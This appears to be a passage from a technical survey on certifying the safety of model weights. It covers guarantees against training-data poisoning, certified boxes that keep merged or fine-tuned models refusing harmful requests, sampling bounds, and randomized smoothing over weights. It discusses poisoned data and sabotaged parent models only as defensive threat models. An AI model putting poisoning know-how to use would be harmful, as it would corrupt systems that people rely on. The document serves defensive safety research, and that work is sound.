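The methods above start with a safe region and keep training inside it. Another approach is to start with the training procedure, work out every set of weights it could produce, and check whether they are all safe. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) developed this approach, called Abstract Gradient Training, in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, for cases where an attacker may have tampered with some of the training data.

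The box begins as a single point, the starting weights. At each training step, the method bounds the gradient (the direction and size of the next change) over every model in the current box and every change the attacker could make to the batch. If the gradient for a weight must lie between $d_L$ and $d_U$, and the learning rate is $\eta$, the weight's limits become

$$\ell \leftarrow \ell - \eta\, d_U, \qquad u \leftarrow u - \eta\, d_L.$$

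When training ends, the box contains every model that the attacker could have produced. Interval or linear bounds then show whether all of them meet the specification.

The box usually grows much faster than the true set of reachable models. Take a model with one weight that starts at 0 and learns to predict the average of ten labels. All ten labels are 1, but an attacker may change any one of them to a value between 0 and 2. We use the squared-error loss $\tfrac12(\theta - y)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.5. After one step the limits are exact, at 0.45 and 0.55. After the second step they are 0.625 and 0.875, while the weight can really only lie between 0.675 and 0.825. After ten steps the box is 11.3 wide, although the true range is still narrower than 0.2. The cause is that a higher weight produces a larger gradient that pulls it back down, and interval arithmetic ignores this connection.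 (The example is our own.)

Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees often need larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. In their clearest success, they fine-tuned the dense layer of a retinal-scan classifier to recognise a new disease, using batches of 6,000 scans. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original model's as long as fewer than about 600 labels in each batch could be wrong. On MNIST, however, an older method that splits the data among 3,000 models gave better guarantees in every setting they compared.

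Compared with projection, this approach places no limits on the weights, so it doesn't interfere with learning. But the result covers only one training procedure, with fixed starting weights, data order and settings, and only the stated changes to the data. It suits a developer who knows exactly how the next update will be done. An auditor who wants to cover updates by strangers needs a safe region instead. The two can also work together. If the box of reachable weights lies inside a certified safe box, the developer can run the update without projection. (This last point is our own inference.)

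Later work has extended the method to other questions about training data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) covers the removal of examples as well as tampering, and uses mixed-integer programming to get tighter limits on the weights. In *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) use the boxes to decide how much random noise will hide any one person's influence on a model. Their training method beat the standard one under matched conditions when the privacy requirement was strict, though they note that it applies to a narrower range of models.

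In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026), Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker bound how much better a model can be expected to do on its training data than on new data. They calculate how far the weights could move if some of the training examples were different, and how that would change the loss. Their bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than those they computed with other sound methods. The largest models in their experiments are again classification layers on top of language models.

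## When is a merged model covered by a certificate its parents share?

A certificate covers a merged model whenever all its parents lie in the same certified box and the merge is a weighted average of them. Nobody has to prove anything new about the merge. If the box has limits $\ell_j \le \theta_j \le u_j$, and the mixing coefficients are non-negative and sum to one, then for every weight

$$\ell_j = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \ell_j \;\le\; \sum_i \lambda_i\, \theta^{(i)}_j \;\le\; \sum_i \lambda_i\, u_j = u_j.$$

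The merged model is therefore in the box, and the original proof applies to every model in the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues don't discuss merging, so we derived this result and the tests of merging rules below ourselves.

This is consistent with the earlier examples, in which two safe models had an unsafe average. Any box containing both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) also contains their average, (0, 0), whose output is always zero, so a sound verifier would never certify the box.

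The argument needs a convex region. A locally invariant domain only has to be connected, which isn't enough. Suppose the two-weight network's output at $x = 1$ must lie between 0.5 and 2. The safe models with positive weights form a connected region that contains (1, 1) and (100, 0.01), but their average, (50.5, 0.505), has an output of about 25.5. Boxes and balls are both convex, so a certificate over either shape also covers weighted averages of the models inside it. A box also covers merges that use different coefficients for each weight, because the proof treats each weight separately. For example, taking the first weight from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is in the smallest box containing both parents but outside the ball of radius 1 around the origin.

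### Certify first, fine-tune inside, then merge

The base model's developer must certify a box and publish its limits before separate teams fine-tune the model. The teams use projection to stay inside the box, and anyone can average the results. The teams don't have to share data or know about each other. The merged model is also in the box, so it can be a parent in later merges.

If the teams fine-tune first, an auditor can still try to certify the smallest box that contains the base and all the parents. But that box may be too wide for the proof to succeed.

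If a box guarantees a failure rate of at most 2%, every average of models inside it also fails at most 2% of the time, however many parents are averaged. Under the earlier bound for merged last layers, three parents with 2% error each could produce a merge with 6% error. The box's guarantee also holds regardless of who trained the parents. A sabotaged parent that lies inside the box can't push an average outside it, whereas safety tests of the parents gave no useful bound when one of them might be sabotaged.

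The certificate covers only the property it states. *Scalable Model Merging with Progressive Layer-wise Distillation* (2025) studies merging rules that use no data. It proves, for a simple classification task, that for any such rule and any two different models, there are two datasets such that each model does almost perfectly on its own dataset but their merge does badly on the two combined. A shared box avoids this problem for safety because every parent has to meet the same specification, and the auditor has already used data to certify the box. The box doesn't protect the parents' new skills, so a merge of a law model and a mathematics model could be certified to refuse dangerous requests and still be poor at both subjects.

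### Which merging rules stay in the box

Suppose the box allows one weight to move by up to 0.02 in either direction from its base value. One parent has raised the weight by 0.018 and another by 0.015, so both are within the limit. The table shows how common merging rules change this weight.

| Rule | Change in the merged model | Inside the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.0165 | Yes |
| Task arithmetic, coefficients of 1 | 0.033 | No |
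| Task arithmetic, coefficients of 0.6 | 0.0198 | Yes |
| TIES, scale of 1 | 0.0165 | Yes |
| DARE with 90% dropped, then an average, if both changes survive | 0.165 | No |
| Spherical interpolation of perpendicular task vectors, halfway | 0.0233 | No |

Task arithmetic adds scaled task vectors to the base. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging to Evolution*, rewrite the formula as

$$\theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i w_i \tau_i = \Big(1 - \sum_i w_i\Big)\theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i w_i\, \theta^{(i)}.$$

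If no coefficient is negative and they sum to at most one, the merged model is a weighted average of the base and the parents. These are all in the box, so the merge is too. If the coefficients sum to more than one, the base gets a negative coefficient and the merge can leave the box, though it stays inside in the 0.6 example. Wang and colleagues say that fixed merging rules in general are confined to the convex hull of the parents, but their proof assumes that the coefficients sum to one.

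Real merges often break that condition. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) cites 0.4 per task as the recommended coefficient for task arithmetic when there is no data for tuning it. At that value, the coefficients add up to 1.2 for three tasks and 3.2 for eight. A total of one may be enough for two parents, however. In one experiment in *AutoMerge* (2026), a coefficient of 0.5 gave the best balance, and the merged model kept about 92% of its parents' abilities on average.

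Subtracting a task vector is a merge with a negative coefficient. If the box extends equally far on either side of the base, as in SafeAdapt, the merge stays inside whenever the absolute values of the coefficients sum to at most one. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic comments raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting a scaled version of the resulting task vector from the original model cut the share to 0.8%. A symmetric box that guarantees low toxicity has to exclude the toxic model, so it also excludes that model's mirror image, which is the base minus the full task vector. A box with separate upper and lower limits can exclude the toxic model without excluding its mirror image.

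TIES works in three steps. It first sets all but the largest changes in each task vector to zero, giving $\hat\tau_i$. For each weight $j$, it then picks the direction with the larger total change, and averages only the changes in that direction:

$$\theta_j = \theta_{\text{base},j} + \lambda \cdot \text{mean}\big\{\hat\tau_{i,j} : \text{sgn}(\hat\tau_{i,j}) = \gamma_j\big\}, \qquad \gamma_j = \text{sgn}\Big(\sum_i \hat\tau_{i,j}\Big).$$

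A TIES merge with a scale $\lambda$ of 1 stays in the box for the same reason as a merge made with RAM, the rule used for part of K2-Horizon. A scale between 0 and 1 only moves each weight back towards the base.

This makes TIES an attractive rule for certified merging. Yadav and colleagues compared it with plain averaging and task arithmetic, using fixed settings. The table gives average scores for T5 language models merged from seven tasks and ViT image models merged from eight.

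| Rule | T5-base | T5-large | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 65.9 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 79.6 |
| Task arithmetic, coefficients of 0.4 | 73.2 | 73.5 | 60.4 | 83.3 |
| TIES, scale of 1 | 69.7 | 74.4 | 72.4 | 86.0 |
| Separate fine-tuned models | 82.8 | 88.8 | 90.5 | 94.2 |

TIES beat the plain average every time and task arithmetic three times out of four. But in a separate test, fixing the scale at 1 instead of tuning it lowered the score from 74.5 to 72.0 for T5-base and from 70.7 to 65.5 for a set of small adapters. If the best scale is above 1, the developer has to choose between the best score and automatic coverage. None of these parents were trained inside a certified box, and training them that way might also change the comparison.

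DARE, introduced by Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, deletes each change with probability $p$ and enlarges the survivors to compensate:

$$\hat\tau_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p, \\ \tau_j/(1-p) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The expected change is still $\tau_j$, which is inside the box, but the certificate has to cover the model that DARE actually produces. With $p = 0.9$, each surviving change becomes ten times larger. To guarantee coverage before an average or a TIES merge, each parent would have to stay within a tenth of the box's width. Yu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning usually changes each weight by no more than 0.002, so most rescaled changes would just fit within our limit of 0.02. Continued pre-training changed weights by around 0.03, which exceeds the limit even before rescaling. Skipping the rescaling would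 keep the merge in the box, but they found that dropping only 30% or 40% of the changes then made models noticeably worse.

For spherical interpolation (SLERP) between two vectors $a$ and $b$ at an angle $\Omega$, the standard formula is

$$\frac{\sin((1-t)\,\Omega)}{\sin \Omega}\, a + \frac{\sin(t\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\, b.$$

The coefficients sum to more than one everywhere between the endpoints, and the sum peaks at $1/\cos(\Omega/2)$ halfway. The size of the peak depends on whether the developer interpolates full weights or task vectors. Fine-tuned versions of one model usually have nearly parallel weight vectors. With a cosine similarity of 0.99, the peak is about 1.0025, so a weight of 0.5 in both parents becomes 0.50125, which is just outside the box if 0.5 was its upper limit. Task vectors are often almost perpendicular, and the peak is then about 1.41. *MAGIC* (2025) extends the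 idea to several models by placing the merged task vector on an ellipsoid whose axes are the parents' task vectors. For eight perpendicular task vectors with equal coefficients, we calculate that the coefficients would sum to about 2.8.

Some developers search outside the hull. Wang and colleagues start from a merge, add random noise to its weights, and move towards the versions that score best. A box has room for this kind of search because it extends in every direction the weights can vary, but the developer has to check the result.

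### Checking the merged model

The auditor can check a merged model by comparing each weight with its two limits, without knowing which rule the developer used to merge. For nine billion weights this means 18 billion comparisons, which is little work for a computer, and storing the limits takes about twice as much space as storing the model. If every weight is within its limits, the certificate covers the merged model, even if the merge coefficients sum to more than one.

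Checking whether a parent is inside the certified region has to include the weights that the certificate treats as fixed. The certified boxes for language tasks so far cover only the last layer, so a parent that also changed earlier layers is outside the region. A parent with its hidden units in a different order is also outside, even if it gives identical outputs, though reordering the units to match the base model may bring it inside.

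The auditor should check the weights as stored, after any rounding. Rounding to the nearest storable value never reverses the order of two numbers, so it can't push a weight past the box's limits if those limits are storable in the same format. Quantising the model to a coarser format later requires another check.

If a merged model falls outside the box, the developer can clip it to the box with the same projection used for updates. In the example, clipping reduces a change of 0.033 to 0.02. The clipped model is certified, but it may have lost some of the skills the merge was meant to combine. Yadav and colleagues found that keeping only the largest 20% of changes in a task vector gave about the same performance as keeping all of them, and that reversing the direction of those largest changes severely reduced performance. Clipping could therefore hurt performance if it shrinks many of the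 largest changes.

We found no tests of clipping on merged models. Results from training inside a box are encouraging but not directly comparable. In the poisoned-apple game, agents that Anisimov and colleagues clipped after every update scored 0.96 on the new layout, the same as agents with no limits. But training could adjust the clipped agents' other weights between clips, whereas a merged model that is clipped once gets no such adjustment. A short period of further training inside the box might recover some of the performance lost to clipping.

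Another option is to shrink all the changes by the same factor until every weight is within its limits. This preserves their relative sizes, but if one weight is far outside its limits, the whole merge can end up close to the base. For changes of 0.033 and 0.010 with the same limit of 0.02, clipping gives 0.02 and 0.010, while shrinking gives 0.02 and about 0.006.

### Several safety properties

A developer may have one box that guarantees refusals and another that guarantees privacy. If the parents all lie in both boxes, their average does too, so it has both properties. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* notes that boxes are easy to intersect, while intersecting regions of arbitrary shape is NP-hard.

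Suppose the second box allows the example weight to change by −0.005 to 0.016. The parent with a change of 0.018 is outside this range, and so is the average, at 0.0165. Clipping the average to 0.016 puts this weight within the limits of both boxes. If each certificate holds with 99% confidence, both hold with at least 98% confidence.

### Parents from different boxes

Two parents can each be in a certified box and still have an unsafe average if the boxes differ. Suppose the two-weight network is safe when it outputs at most 2 at $x = 1$, and the base model is (1, 1). One box allows $w_1$ to range from 0.5 to 2 and $w_2$ from 0.5 to 1. The other swaps these ranges. Both boxes contain the base, and the highest output in either is 2, so both are safe. The parents (2, 1) and (1, 2) are each in one of the boxes, but their average, (1.5, 1.5), outputs 2.25.

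This could easily happen by accident if a model has several saved boxes and each team picks the one that suits its own update. Teams that plan to merge their models all need to use the same box or stay in the intersection of their boxes.

We found no published work that fine-tunes several models inside one certified box and then merges them. The closest we found is *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* by Mohammadi, Badiei and colleagues (2026), in which several clients train Bayesian networks on private data and a server averages the weights once. They note that safe boxes from different clients may not stay safe after averaging. If each of two parents can be anywhere in its own box, their possible averages fill exactly the box whose limits are the averages of the parents' limits. The server has to verify this new box. In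 our example, the new box allows both weights to range from 0.5 to 1.5, and it fails verification.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on small networks that classify digits and clothing, with two, three or five clients. The boxes were narrow, extending at most 0.00007 on either side of their centres. The server combined one box from each client, verified the averaged box, and added up the probabilities of the combinations that passed. Across the datasets and network designs, the average proven probability that the merged network was safe ranged from 22.5% to 46.9%. Searching for safe boxes directly around the merged model raised that range to 72.6% to 91.2%. Both methods give lower limits on the same probability, so the gap comes from the proof method, not the networks' safety.

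More clients made the gap wider. One reason is that the probabilities multiply. If each of five clients has boxes that contain 90% of its possible models, the combinations cover only 59% of the possible merges. Five clients with eight boxes each also produce 32,768 combinations, and the researchers checked at most 20,000 for each property.

Other theory on merging makes assumptions that a certified box could replace. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* gives a bound that does not need a shared box. The loss of an equal average of two models exceeds their mean loss by at most $\tfrac{L}{8}\lVert\theta^{(1)} - \theta^{(2)}\rVert^2$, where $L$ limits how sharply the loss curves. As with the similar formula for outputs, it is hard to prove a value of $L$ for the whole segment. *Communication-Efficient Personalized Adaptation via Federated-Local Model Merging* (2026) assumes that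 every average of its two models stays in a region of low loss. A certified limit on the loss over a box containing both models would prove this assumption.

*Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) gives a different guarantee, a limit on how much worse a merged model can do on new data than on the few examples used to fit the merge. The guarantee comes from fitting the merge to data, so the parents don't need certificates, but it doesn't show that every average of them is safe.

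## What can sampling and added noise guarantee for models too large to verify?

Sampling can show that most models in a region are safe, and averaging over noise can limit how fast a safety score falls as the weights move. Both methods work on models of any size because they don't need to analyse the network's layers, but neither shows that every model in a region is safe. In the best-documented case, Qwen2.5-7B, the noise guarantee also covers a much shorter distance than ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights.

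### Testing random members of a region

The simplest test draws models at random from the region, for example by choosing random mixing coefficients, and checks each one against the specification. If $k$ of $n$ models fail, the Clopper-Pearson bound gives an upper limit on the share of the region that fails. The limit is the $q$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, q^i (1-q)^{n-i} = \beta,$$

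where $1-\beta$ is the confidence. The left-hand side is the chance of seeing $k$ failures or fewer when the true share is $q$. If the true share were any larger, a result this good would have a probability below $\beta$.

When no model fails, the equation becomes $(1-q)^n = \beta$. For 300 draws and 95% confidence, the limit $q$ is just under 1%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so at this confidence level the limit is close to $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. A single failure in 300 raises the limit to 1.6%. The Hoeffding margin would give 7.1% for no failures in 300, because it is the same size however rare failures are.

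Chen and colleagues applied the Clopper-Pearson bound to Qwen2.5-7B with 100,000 samples. They concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01 per weight, and more than 65% at 0.02. These noise levels were probably reported as ten times higher than they were. The appendix that reports them also lists a level as 0.03 that the main text lists as 0.003, and the paper's raw figures show the safety score holding steady only up to 0.001.

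Whichever noise level is right, this claim covers only most directions. More sampling doesn't help when the unsafe part of a region is as small as in the earlier example with one sensitive direction.

When Chen's group added noise of 0.005 per weight to a small GPT-2 model, its loss on its original training text rose from 3.05 to 3.07. Fine-tuning on ordinary web text instead raised the loss to 3.51, though it moved the weights only a hundredth as far as the noise did. These measurements don't support the group's argument that, at equal distances, harmless fine-tuning should do less damage than random noise because its purpose is to improve the model.

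The result also depends on how the tester draws the models. Suppose there are twenty parents and the tester draws mixing coefficients uniformly from all possible combinations. The chance that any parent gets more than half the weight is $20/2^{19}$, or about 1 in 26,000. A test of 300 random merges would almost certainly include no such merge, yet a developer might well choose one that is 90% one model.

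Selecting among merges weakens the claim further. If 1% of merges are unsafe and a developer generates 100 at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one is unsafe. A developer who then keeps the most capable of the 100 could end up with an unsafe one.

### Searching for the worst merge

An auditor who wants to refute a safety claim can search for the mixing coefficients that give the highest failure rate, instead of sampling merges at random. Developers already use this kind of search to find good merges. *Model Merging* describes evolutionary methods that generate merges, score them on validation data and use the scores to decide what to try next. *Dynamic Fisher-weighted Model Merging via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) also automates the search for good merges, and warns that a merged model needs a safety check before deployment.

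Bayesian optimisation fits a simple model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next test. On the earlier path with a hidden stretch of unsafe models, eleven evenly spaced tests found only safe models, with outputs of 3, 1 and 1 at $t = 0.3$, 0.4 and 0.5. A parabola through those three points has its lowest value at $t = 0.45$. A twelfth test there gives 0.75, below the required 0.8, which refutes the claim that the whole path is safe.

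Searches of this kind are practical because a merge of $K$ parents has only $K-1$ free coefficients, however large the models are. Most of the work is building and testing each candidate. The refusal rate is flat across the floor of a safety basin, so it can't guide the search there. The model's probability of refusing changes more smoothly and is probably a better score to search with, with complete answers used for the final check.

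The auditor should retest any failing merge on new prompts, because a search over many merges will also turn up some that failed by chance. Suppose 200 merges all have a true failure rate of 1%, and the auditor tests each on its own 200 prompts. The worst result will very probably be 3% or higher. If a merge still fails on new prompts, it is enough on its own to refute the claim. A search that finds no failures could have missed a narrow unsafe area.

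### Testing on a grid

A finite set of tests can cover a whole region if we know how fast the score can change. Benning (2025), in *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization*, sets out the standard argument. Suppose a function $f$ satisfies

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,\lVert x - y\rVert$$

for every pair of points. Then a test at $x$ determines $f$ to within $\varepsilon$ everywhere in a ball of radius $\varepsilon/L$ around $x$. If such balls cover the region, the tests at their centres cover it too. The number of balls grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

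To see what this means for merges, suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is 5%, and every merge we test fails at most 3% of the time. Suppose also that shifting a share $s$ of the mix from some parents to others changes the failure rate by at most $20s$ percentage points. The two points of slack then cover every merge that is within a 10% shift of a tested one. The table shows how many tests are enough if we use evenly spaced coefficients. (The calculation is our own.)

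| Parents | Step between coefficients | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/5 | 6 |
| 3 | 1/7 | 36 |
| 6 | 1/15 | 15,504 |
| 20 | 1/50 | about $4.6 \times 10^{16}$ |

Choosing the test points more cleverly doesn't remove the exponential growth in the worst case. As *High Dimensional Optimization through the Lens of Machine Learning* (2021) explains, an opponent could put the lowest value in whichever grid cell the tester checks last. Random points have the same problem. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) gives a formula for how thoroughly they cover a region. With 300 random merges, it guarantees with 95% confidence that the distance from any merge to the nearest tested one is at most 2.9% of the region's diameter for two parents and 56% for six.

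The limit $L$ is a bigger obstacle, because someone has to prove it. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers with a proven limit on how much the output can change when the input changes. A model with 145 million parameters and a limit below 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly. Matching the ordinary model's 39.4% required letting the proven limit rise to $10^{264}$. The true sensitivity is probably far lower, since the largest value inside that network on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160.

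Newhouse et al. give limits for changes to the input, but they note that changes to the weights are closely related. Changing one layer's weights alters the next layer's input, and the later layers can amplify that change. A grid based on a limit anywhere near $10^{264}$ would be useless.

A failure rate based on complete answers may have no finite $L$. When two tokens have almost equal scores, an arbitrarily small change in the weights can swap their order and turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

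### Randomized smoothing over weights

Averaging the score over random noise avoids this problem because, for any network, the average can't change faster than a known limit. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible guarantee of this kind for noise added to a classifier's input. Chen and colleagues apply it to noise added to a language model's weights.

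Let $S(\theta)$ be a safety score between 0 and 1, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. The smoothed score is the average over noised copies of the model:

$$\bar S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[S(\theta + \epsilon)\big].$$

Suppose the audited model $\theta_0$ has a smoothed score of $p$, and someone moves its weights a distance $r$ to $\theta_1$. Then

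$$\bar S(\theta_1) \;\ge\; \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\Big).$$

In this section, $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, not the specification score. We can derive the formula in four steps:

1. The noised copies of $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ form two clouds of the same shape, with centres $r$ apart. The clouds differ only along the line through their centres, so only a model's position along that line matters.
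2. Imagine an opponent who decides which models are safe, but must make a share $p$ of the first cloud safe. To do the most damage to the second cloud, the opponent makes the models farthest along the line unsafe, because these are the most common in the second cloud relative to the first. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, proves that no other choice is worse.
3. The safe models are then those less than some distance $c$ along the line from $\theta_0$. A share $\Phi(c/\sigma)$ of the first cloud is safe, so $c = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.
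4. The second cloud's centre is $r$ further along, so a share $\Phi((c - r)/\sigma)$ of it is safe. Substituting for $c$ gives the formula.

For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen's group put $p$ at 0.9 or more for refusals on AdvBench with $\sigma = 0.003$. With $p = 0.9$, the guarantee falls quickly:

| Distance moved, $r$ | Guaranteed smoothed score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.83 |
| 0.003 | 0.61 |
| 0.0038 | 0.50 |
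| 0.01 | 0.02 |

In a simpler and weaker version, the smoothed score changes by at most $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$ per unit of distance, which is 133 here. Grid testing needs this kind of limit, and it holds without any analysis of the network.

The noise is far longer than these moves. Qwen2.5-7B has about 7.6 billion weights, so noise of 0.003 on each has a total length of about 260, which is about 68,000 times the distance at which the guarantee falls to 0.5. The guarantee covers only such short moves because it must hold even for a move entirely in the worst direction, whereas the noise is spread over billions of directions.

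### The guaranteed distance and real fine-tuning

Real fine-tuning moves the weights much further than 0.0038. The shortest distance in the earlier table, 0.071 for fine-tuning on harmful examples, is 18 times as far, and the formula's guarantee at that distance is practically zero. The distance also depends heavily on the learning rate. In an earlier version of the paper, *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (2025), training on the harmful examples at a learning rate fifty times higher moved the weights by 26.9.

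Reinforcement learning may move weights less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed the weights substantially less in both models it tested, with equal amounts of data and numbers of steps. But *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found changes of similar size in versions of Qwen3-14B, with about 98% of the weights changing in each.

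Small changes to each weight add up in a model with billions of them. In the two reinforcement learning runs that *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured, essentially no weight moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its group. But if each of Qwen's 7.6 billion weights moved by only one millionth, the total distance would be 0.087, about 23 times the distance at which the guarantee reaches 0.5. We estimate that even rounding weights of around 0.02 to bfloat16, a common 16-bit storage format, moves a model of this size by about 3.

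A higher $p$ would help, but sampling limits how high a $p$ anyone can prove. Even if all of Chen's 100,000 samples had been safe, the proven $p$ at the same confidence level would be about 0.99995, and the guarantee would fall to 0.5 at a distance of 0.012. To extend that distance to 0.071 with $\sigma = 0.003$, the share of unsafe answers would have to be below $10^{-123}$, which is too small to establish by sampling.

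The distance grows in proportion to the noise, provided that the model still works. Chen's group therefore tried training a GPT-2 model of 127 million parameters with noise of 0.01 per weight. When tested without noise, its loss was 3.11, slightly worse than the 3.05 from ordinary training. With noise of 0.035, its loss was 3.52, compared with 7.41 for the ordinarily trained model. The group measured how well the model predicted text, not whether it refused harmful requests, and has not yet tried the method on a large model.

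An earlier application involved much larger distances. Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, trained an image classifier to give chosen answers to a set of marked images, so that its owner could recognise a stolen copy. During training, they added noise to the weights with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of up to 1. Their certificate uses the median score of the noised copies instead of the average. If 84% of the copies score at least $m$, the median is still at least $m$ after the weights move a distance of $\sigma$.

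On small photographs from CIFAR-10, this guaranteed that the median copy would still recognise at least 51% of the marked images after any weight change of length 1. The most damaging change found by a search ruined the classifier's ordinary accuracy at a distance of 1.8, so the certificate covers a fair part of the range in which the classifier stays useful. But one pass of fine-tuning moved the weights by 2.85, even at a low learning rate. Training for the watermark also lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.3 points.

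### A guarantee about noised models

Smoothing guarantees the average score of noised copies of $\theta_1$, but not the score of $\theta_1$ itself. One exact set of weights has no effect on an average over a continuous distribution, so $\theta_1$ could fail on every prompt while its smoothed score stayed at 1. *Position* (2025), a critique of certified robustness, likewise stresses that when noise is added to inputs, the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier.

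Results with and without noise can differ greatly in practice. After Bansal's group fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 classifier for 50 passes through the data, the smoothed test still recognised all the marked images, while the same classifier without noise recognised 9.4% of them.

To benefit from the guarantee, a developer has to run the model with noise. If the developer draws new noise for every request, the smoothed score is the system's true average score, but changing billions of weights each time would take a lot of computation. The noise also makes the model somewhat less capable, as the earlier drop in Qwen's coding score showed.

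Chen and colleagues suggest drawing the noise once and report that a single draw performs about as well as many. Their theoretical argument depends on a limit on how fast the unsmoothed score can change, but that limit is unknown, and smoothing was supposed to remove the need for it. An average score of 0.9 could also mean that one noised copy in ten fails on every request. A model made from a single draw therefore needs to be tested directly.

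Another option is to take a majority vote among the noised copies on whether to refuse, as Cohen's classifiers do with labels. For a single prompt, let $p$ be the share of copies that answer safely. The vote is safe whenever $p > 0.5$, so 0.5 is a natural level for a guarantee about one prompt. For an average over many prompts, though, a score of 0.5 would mean that half the answers are unsafe.

### Two uses for merges

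Smoothing can cover a path between two parents if we test enough points along it. This derivation and the next are our own. With $\sigma = 0.003$ and a proven smoothed score of 0.9 at a point, the score stays above 0.5 for 0.0038 in either direction. Each test therefore covers 0.0077 of the path, so a path of length 1 needs about 130 tests. Guaranteeing a score above 0.8 along the whole path takes about 380 tests.

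The tests can be small. Each sample needs one noised model and one randomly chosen prompt. If all the answers are safe, 75 samples per point, or about 10,000 for the whole path, are enough to show with 95% overall confidence that every point scores at least 0.9. A model that is safe 95% of the time would rarely give 75 safe answers in a row, so it would need more samples.

The problem is that real paths are long. Qwen2.5-7B and its official fine-tuned version, Qwen2.5-7B-1M, are 152 apart in weight space, so covering the path between them would take about 20,000 points. The possible merges of three or more parents fill a surface or a solid instead of a line, so the number of points again grows exponentially with the number of parents.

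We can avoid the dependence on length by adding noise to the mixing coefficients instead of the weights. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes a precedent for inputs, in which researchers reduced the number of dimensions before adding noise. For two parents, let $g(t)$ be the safety score of the merge at fraction $t$. We average $g(t + \eta)$ over normal noise $\eta$ with standard deviation 0.1, using the nearer parent if the noise takes the coefficient below 0 or above 1. The same formula applies, with distance now measured in $t$. A smoothed score of 0.9 at one point guarantees a smoothed score of at least 0.5 within 0.128 on either side, so four tests that each score at least 0.9 can cover the whole path, however far apart the parents are.

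This works for any merging rule with numerical settings, including SLERP and task arithmetic, because the formula doesn't depend on how the settings produce the weights. The guarantee covers only merges of those parents, and it applies to noised merges, so wide noise can hide a narrow failure. On the earlier path with a hidden unsafe stretch, the merge at $t = 0.45$ is unsafe, but its smoothed score is 0.82 because most merges around it are safe.

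Noise on the coefficients is much easier to use in deployment. The developer picks a target such as $t = 0.5$, adds the noise once, then builds and releases the resulting merge. If $g$ is 1 for merges that meet the specification and 0 for the rest, the smoothed score is the probability that the released merge is safe. The developer must accept the first draw, because redrawing until a merge does well on some other test changes that probability.

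### What PAC-Bayes bounds add

Smoothing predicts a model's score before anyone tests it. PAC-Bayes bounds instead use test results to put an upper limit on the true average failure rate over a distribution of models. They are useful when a developer chooses the models after seeing those results.

The auditor first fixes a distribution over weights, the prior $P$. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) stresses that this choice must not depend on the test sample. The developer can then choose any other distribution, the posterior $Q$, after seeing the sample. Let $e(\theta)$ be a model's true failure rate and $\hat e(\theta)$ its failure rate on $N$ independently drawn prompts. One standard version of the bound is

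$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim Q}\big[e(\theta)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim Q}\big[\hat e(\theta)\big] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\beta)}{2N}},$$

with confidence $1-\beta$. The term $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,P)$ measures how much $Q$ differs from $P$. As *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) points out, the bound holds for every $Q$ at once, which is why the developer is free to choose.

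For two clouds of noised models whose centres are $r$ apart, the KL term is $r^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The table compares the two methods for $\sigma = 0.003$. The smoothing column assumes $p = 0.9$ for the audited model, and the PAC-Bayes column assumes 10,000 prompts and 95% confidence. (The calculations are our own.)

| Distance from the audited model | Smoothed score guaranteed in advance (%) | PAC-Bayes margin (percentage points) |
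|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 2.0 |
| 0.003 | 61 | 2.1 |
| 0.071 | 0 | 12.0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 41.7 |
| 3.14 | 0 | over 100 |

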